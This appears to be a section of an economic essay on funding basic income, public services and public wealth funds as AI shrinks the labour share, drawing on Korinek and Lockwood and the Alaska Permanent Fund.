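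In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive occupations rise about as much as GDP, so hands-on care would cost roughly the same share of GDP as it would without AI. The government could afford this care unless it relied on taxing wages. At zero growth, free services are sustainable as long as people's needs stay constant, but they take a larger share of a fixed national income as the population ages. Free services also cannot replace cash entirely, because people still have to buy food and clothes.

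### Taxes when wages shrink

All three proposals depend on a tax base that can survive a falling labour share. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could raise from wages:

maximum revenue as a share of GDP = *s* / (1 + *εs*)

Here *s* is the labour share and *ε* (epsilon) measures how strongly people cut their work when a tax reduces their take-home pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of GDP when the labour share is 60 percent, 37 percent when it is 45 percent, and 5 percent when it is 5 percent. Even the first of these requires a tax rate of 77 percent, so practical limits are much lower.

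They recommend moving first to taxes on consumption, which apply to spending whether the money came from wages, dividends or an inheritance. A permanent 25 percent tax on purchases is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on all future wages and on all the wealth people own when the tax begins. Combined with an equal payment to everyone, the tax also redistributes money. With a 20 percent tax and a payment of $9,000, someone who spends $30,000 gains $3,000, while someone who spends $300,000 loses $51,000.

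Taxing the ordinary return on capital discourages the investment that makes later growth possible, a drawback that a consumption tax avoids. If someone invests $100 at 5 percent, it grows to $265 in 20 years. A 40 percent tax on each year's return would leave only $181, while a person who spent the $100 immediately would pay nothing. Rents, meaning returns beyond what an owner needs to make an activity worthwhile, are a better target. A tax on the value of bare land doesn't reduce the amount of land, and a tax on monopoly profits need not discourage production. But monopoly profits are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

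Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to proposals for taxing AI. They would tax chatbot subscriptions or household robot services when consumers buy them, but would mostly leave businesses' robots and computer chips untaxed at this stage. They accept taxes on this equipment as a fallback if a government can't raise enough from consumption. While most people still work, taxing machines that replace workers may also steer companies towards inventions that raise wages, but this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

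Raising all current American tax revenue from a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent, because consumption is about two-thirds of income. If owners of capital saved so much that consumption fell to 45 percent of income, the rate would have to be about 56 percent. A rate that high would encourage people to evade the tax and to do more for themselves instead of buying taxed services.

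Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy, so they recommend taxing AI capital directly. They compare this to choosing how much of a growing forest to cut each year. In their simplest model, the best tax rate is about 4 percent of AI capital a year, however fast it grows. If AI capital grows from 100 to 120 in a year, the government takes 4.8 for people to consume and leaves 115.2, so both the capital and human consumption grow by about 15 percent a year. Under different assumptions about how people value future consumption, the best rate is about 11 percent.

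The forest model shows how much the government should take, but it assumes that the government still can. A government might struggle to tax AI systems or their owners if those systems controlled nearly all production. The advice about consumption taxes is more solid, since many countries already have value-added taxes they could extend. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into the analysis.

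### Financing welfare without growth

Langridge and Büchs (2026) examine the tax base from a post-growth perspective in *Financing ‘sustainable welfare’*. They reviewed 98 articles and judged each way of funding welfare by whether it was independent of growth, redistributed income, protected people's basic needs and reduced ecological harm. They found that no option was fully independent of growth.

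Income, consumption and emissions taxes bring in less when the economy shrinks. Taxes on wealth have a similar problem, because shares and houses also lose value. A tax on the area of land that someone owns is steadier, because the area doesn't change in a recession. Governments can create money at any growth rate, but inflation limits how much they can spend this way.

Carbon taxes are a poor source of permanent funding because they are meant to eliminate the emissions they tax. If emissions fall 7 percent a year, revenue halves in about ten years unless the government doubles the rate. Taxes on home energy also hit poor households hardest, although Langridge and Büchs note that returning the money through a basic income or public services can offset this.

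Langridge and Büchs test whether a tax's revenue falls when GDP falls. This is stricter than zero growth requires, because an income tax in a flat economy brings in the same amount every year. They accept that a stationary economy could keep funding its welfare state as long as needs also stayed constant. Funding becomes a problem when ageing or unemployment raises those needs, or while an economy is deliberately shrinking. They therefore want to combine several taxes with efforts to prevent illness and poverty, and doubt that tax changes alone would be enough.

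### How large a public wealth fund would have to be

A public wealth fund owns shares, bonds and property on behalf of citizens, and can pay them a dividend or support public services. A fund that pays out 4 percent of its value each year must be worth 250 percent of GDP to provide 10 percent of GDP annually (10 / 0.04). In the United States, that is roughly the combined value of all listed companies. Norway's oil fund is worth about four times the country's GDP, but few countries have so much oil per person.

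To stay the same size relative to GDP, a fund can pay out only about *r* − *g*, where *r* is the real return on its investments and *g* is the growth rate. The table shows what a fund worth 250 percent of GDP could pay.

| Growth | Real return | Sustainable payout | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 4 percent | 4 percent | 10 percent of GDP |
| 0 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent | 2.5 percent of GDP |
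| 2 percent | 6 percent | 4 percent | 10 percent of GDP |
| 15 percent | 16 percent | 1 percent | 2.5 percent of GDP |
| 15 percent | 19 percent | 4 percent | 10 percent of GDP |

A high interest-growth gap hurts a government that owes money but helps one that owns assets through a fund, so a government with both has some insurance. A fixed payout rate is a more serious problem when returns are low than when they are high. If returns fall to 1 percent in an economy that isn't growing, a fund that keeps paying 4 percent will eventually run out. If it pays 4 percent while earning 16 percent in a boom, its payments still grow 12 percent a year, but more slowly than other incomes.

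### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska has paid residents a dividend from a public wealth fund for longer than anywhere else. Voters created its fund in 1976, after state legislators had quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million from oil. Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* sets out the rules:

- At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into the principal, which the constitution forbids anyone to spend.
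- Realised earnings, such as dividends and profits from selling shares, go into a reserve that legislators can spend by a simple majority.
- State law limits the yearly draw to 5 percent of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years.

The fund was worth $89.3 billion in April 2026. The draw for the 2027 fiscal year is about $4 billion, and these draws now provide over 66 percent of the state's general revenue.

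Averaging protects the budget from sudden market swings, but it makes payments lag when the fund grows quickly. The rule pays out 5 percent of the fund's current value if that value is constant, about 4.6 percent if it grows 2 percent a year, and only about 2.9 percent if it grows 15 percent a year. Low returns are more dangerous than this lag, because the fund's target return of inflation plus 5 percent just covers the payout (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2025). If the fund earned 3 percent after inflation and kept paying 5 percent, it would lose half its real value in about 35 years.

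The reserve can also run short while the fund as a whole is healthy. If managers hold on to shares that are rising in value, the fund has few realised earnings to spend. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Trustees Paper 9* (2021) describes this problem, and the corporation wants a constitutional amendment to merge the two accounts.

Nearly every Alaska resident, including children, has received a dividend each year since 1982. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, studied whether the dividend made people work less. They compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share who worked part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

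Studies of lottery winners imply that the dividend should have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think that people spent their dividends locally, which created jobs that offset this effect. Their evidence for this is indirect, and the payment, about $3,900 a year for the average family, may be too small to make many people quit. Alaskan workers also paid no tax to fund it, so the result provides little evidence about a UBI of $9,000 per person funded by taxes on workers.

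Jones and Marinescu note that because the fund invests around the world, each year's payment depends little on Alaska's own economy or that year's oil production. The fund could keep paying if Alaska's economy stopped growing, but it would probably pay less if the world economy did.

### The fight over the dividend

Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so paying dividends leaves less of the fund's money for schools and roads. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap. The next year the state's supreme court ruled that legislators could set the amount regardless of the formula in state law.

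They have done so ever since. This year's payment is $1,200, including $200 in energy relief, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The formula would have given each person about $3,900, according to Keithley's *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026). Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, calls the $2,700 difference a tax that falls hardest on poorer families. The loss is proportionally larger for them, at over 13 percent of a $20,000 income but only 1.4 percent of a $200,000 income.

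Paying residents more would also strain the state budget. After record investment returns in 2021, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed giving half of each year's draw to residents. Juneau Empire's *Permanent fund earnings were record breaking but annual draws are average* reported that this would leave the state about $500 million short even if oil prices stayed high. In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend with one last payment of $10,000 (Stone 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*).

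Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, and only the principal has been safe. A country that replaced wages with dividends would need stronger guarantees, because people can live without Alaska's cheque but not without their main income.

### Results at three growth rates

The table assumes that the labour share stays roughly constant at 0 and 2 percent growth and falls sharply at 15 percent.

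| Proposal | 0 percent | 2 percent | 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI linked to GDP | Works if needs elsewhere are stable | Works | Works if taxes reach capital income |
| Job guarantee | Works if hours fall as productivity rises | Works | Affordable, but useful work may be scarce |
| Free public services | Works, but ageing means painful tax rises | Works, with less painful tax rises | Works if funding doesn't rely on wages |
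| Wealth fund paying 4 percent | Works only if returns stay near 4 percent | Works if returns are near 6 percent | Payments rise but probably lag behind GDP |
| Wage tax | Works if people keep their jobs | Works | Fails as the labour share collapses |
| Consumption tax | Works | Works | Works until owners reinvest nearly everything |
| Tax on land value | Works | Works | Works if land values keep up with GDP |
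| Tax on land area | Works | Needs regular increases | Falls behind quickly |
| Tax on capital returns | Works, but discourages investment | Works, but discourages investment | Raises the most, if capital can't leave |
| Carbon tax | Fades as emissions fall | Fades as emissions fall | Fades unless the boom runs on fossil fuels |

Each institution in the table works only under certain conditions, but the conditions differ, which is a good reason to combine the institutions. A consumption tax and a land tax could fund a basic income and free services at all three growth rates, and a wealth fund could add to that funding when capital income is high.

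### Whether dependence has only moved

If AI profits pay for everyone's security, people who used to depend on wages will depend on those profits instead, but the profits won't have to grow. A payment of 10 percent of GDP can continue as long as the economy keeps producing, even if output stays the same each year. AI companies with constant profits could therefore support constant payments in a stationary state.

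The new dependence is still worrying, because profits swing more than wages and belong to fewer people. Workers can also strike if their employers treat them badly, whereas people who live on a dividend can withhold only their votes.

Tying payments to a share of all income deals with part of this problem. Suppose a country has a national income of 100, needs revenue of 20, and doesn't know whether AI will take over most work.

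| Tax | Revenue if wages are 60 and profits 40 | Revenue if wages are 20 and profits 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of wages | 20 | 6.7 |
| Half of profits | 20 | 40 |
| A fifth of all income | 20 | 20 |

A government that funded its welfare state with the 40 from profits would struggle to pay for it if AI fell short of expectations and profits fell back. With the broad tax, the government doesn't have to guess who will earn the money.

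Reserves can cover a temporary loss of revenue. If half the revenue behind a payment of 10 percent of GDP disappeared for three years, the government would need savings of 15 percent of GDP to keep paying. Saving that much for a slump is feasible, but no reserve can replace revenue that is permanently lost.

Diversification limits the damage from a crash in one industry. Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Fact or Myth Understanding the Alaska Permanent Fund* (2026) explains that the fund spreads its money across shares, bonds, property and infrastructure because a single share index would leave it exposed to a few industries. If AI companies make up 30 percent of a fund and lose 60 percent of their value, the fund loses 18 percent. But if AI drives most of the economy, property and other companies' shares will rise and fall with it, and diversification will protect the fund less.

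### Buying a stake before wages fall

A country would have to start a fund long before it needed the money. If returns exceed growth by 4 percentage points, a government that puts 5 percent of GDP into the fund every year will take 28 years to build it up to 250 percent of GDP. At 1 percent a year, it will take 61 years. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) compares the present with the periods when governments created the welfare state and the modern income tax, and notes that they sometimes made such changes late.

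Korinek and Lockwood see public ownership of shares as insurance. If AI takes over most work, the fund does well just as wage taxes stop raising enough revenue. The fund earns little if AI stalls, but wages still support the tax system in that case. This does protect the government, but buying shares at today's prices means paying for the AI profits that investors already expect. The government earns more than an ordinary return only if AI turns out to be more profitable than investors expect.

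Several proposals from 2026 follow this approach. In April OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which suggested a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper also suggested relying more on capital taxes and considering taxes on automated labour. It left open how much AI companies would contribute. Such a fund could also give governments and voters a financial reason to be lenient with AI companies, which would benefit OpenAI.

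The American government began funding "Trump Accounts" in July, with $1,000 of shares for each child born from 2025 to 2028. The accounts are close to what Korinek and Lockwood call universal basic capital, but far too small to replace wages. After 18 years at a real return of 5 percent, $1,000 would become about $2,400, enough to pay out $96 a year.

South Korea has stronger reasons to act early. Its factories have over 1,000 robots for every 10,000 workers, and its birth rate has fallen to around 0.75 children per woman (Humm, 2026, *Building The New Equilibrium Economy*). In May the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested paying citizens a "national dividend" from the extra tax revenue from the AI boom. The payment could begin at once, but it would be the first thing to disappear if the boom ended.

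### Profits that can leave, and countries without AI

If a country taxes AI profits heavily, companies may report them elsewhere. Data centres take years to move, but a company can transfer its patents to a low-tax country much faster. In January 2026 the countries behind a 2021 agreement on a 15 percent minimum tax for multinationals exempted American-based groups from two of its main rules. Most of the leading AI companies outside China are American, so other countries have lost some of their power to stop these companies from shifting profits.

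Consumption taxes are harder to escape because a company can move but its customers mostly stay. If a country's residents spend the equivalent of 5 percent of GDP on foreign AI services, a 20 percent tax on those purchases raises 1 percent of GDP. That revenue helps, but the tax reaches only a small part of worldwide income from AI, and residents may pay it through higher prices.

Concentrated ownership makes any of these taxes harder to pass, because a few very rich owners can threaten to leave and can spend heavily on elections. Building public ownership early weakens this threat, since a government that already holds the shares doesn't need a tax to collect the profits.

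Shares also let a country benefit from AI that it doesn't produce. Norway's fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, including large stakes in American technology companies. In November 2025 the Marshall Islands began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter from a trust fund financed largely with American money. Most poor countries have neither oil nor such a benefactor. The Philippines earns about 8 percent of its GDP from call centres and other outsourced office work. AI may soon do this work more cheaply, and the country could then lose the income it would need to buy a share of AI's profits.
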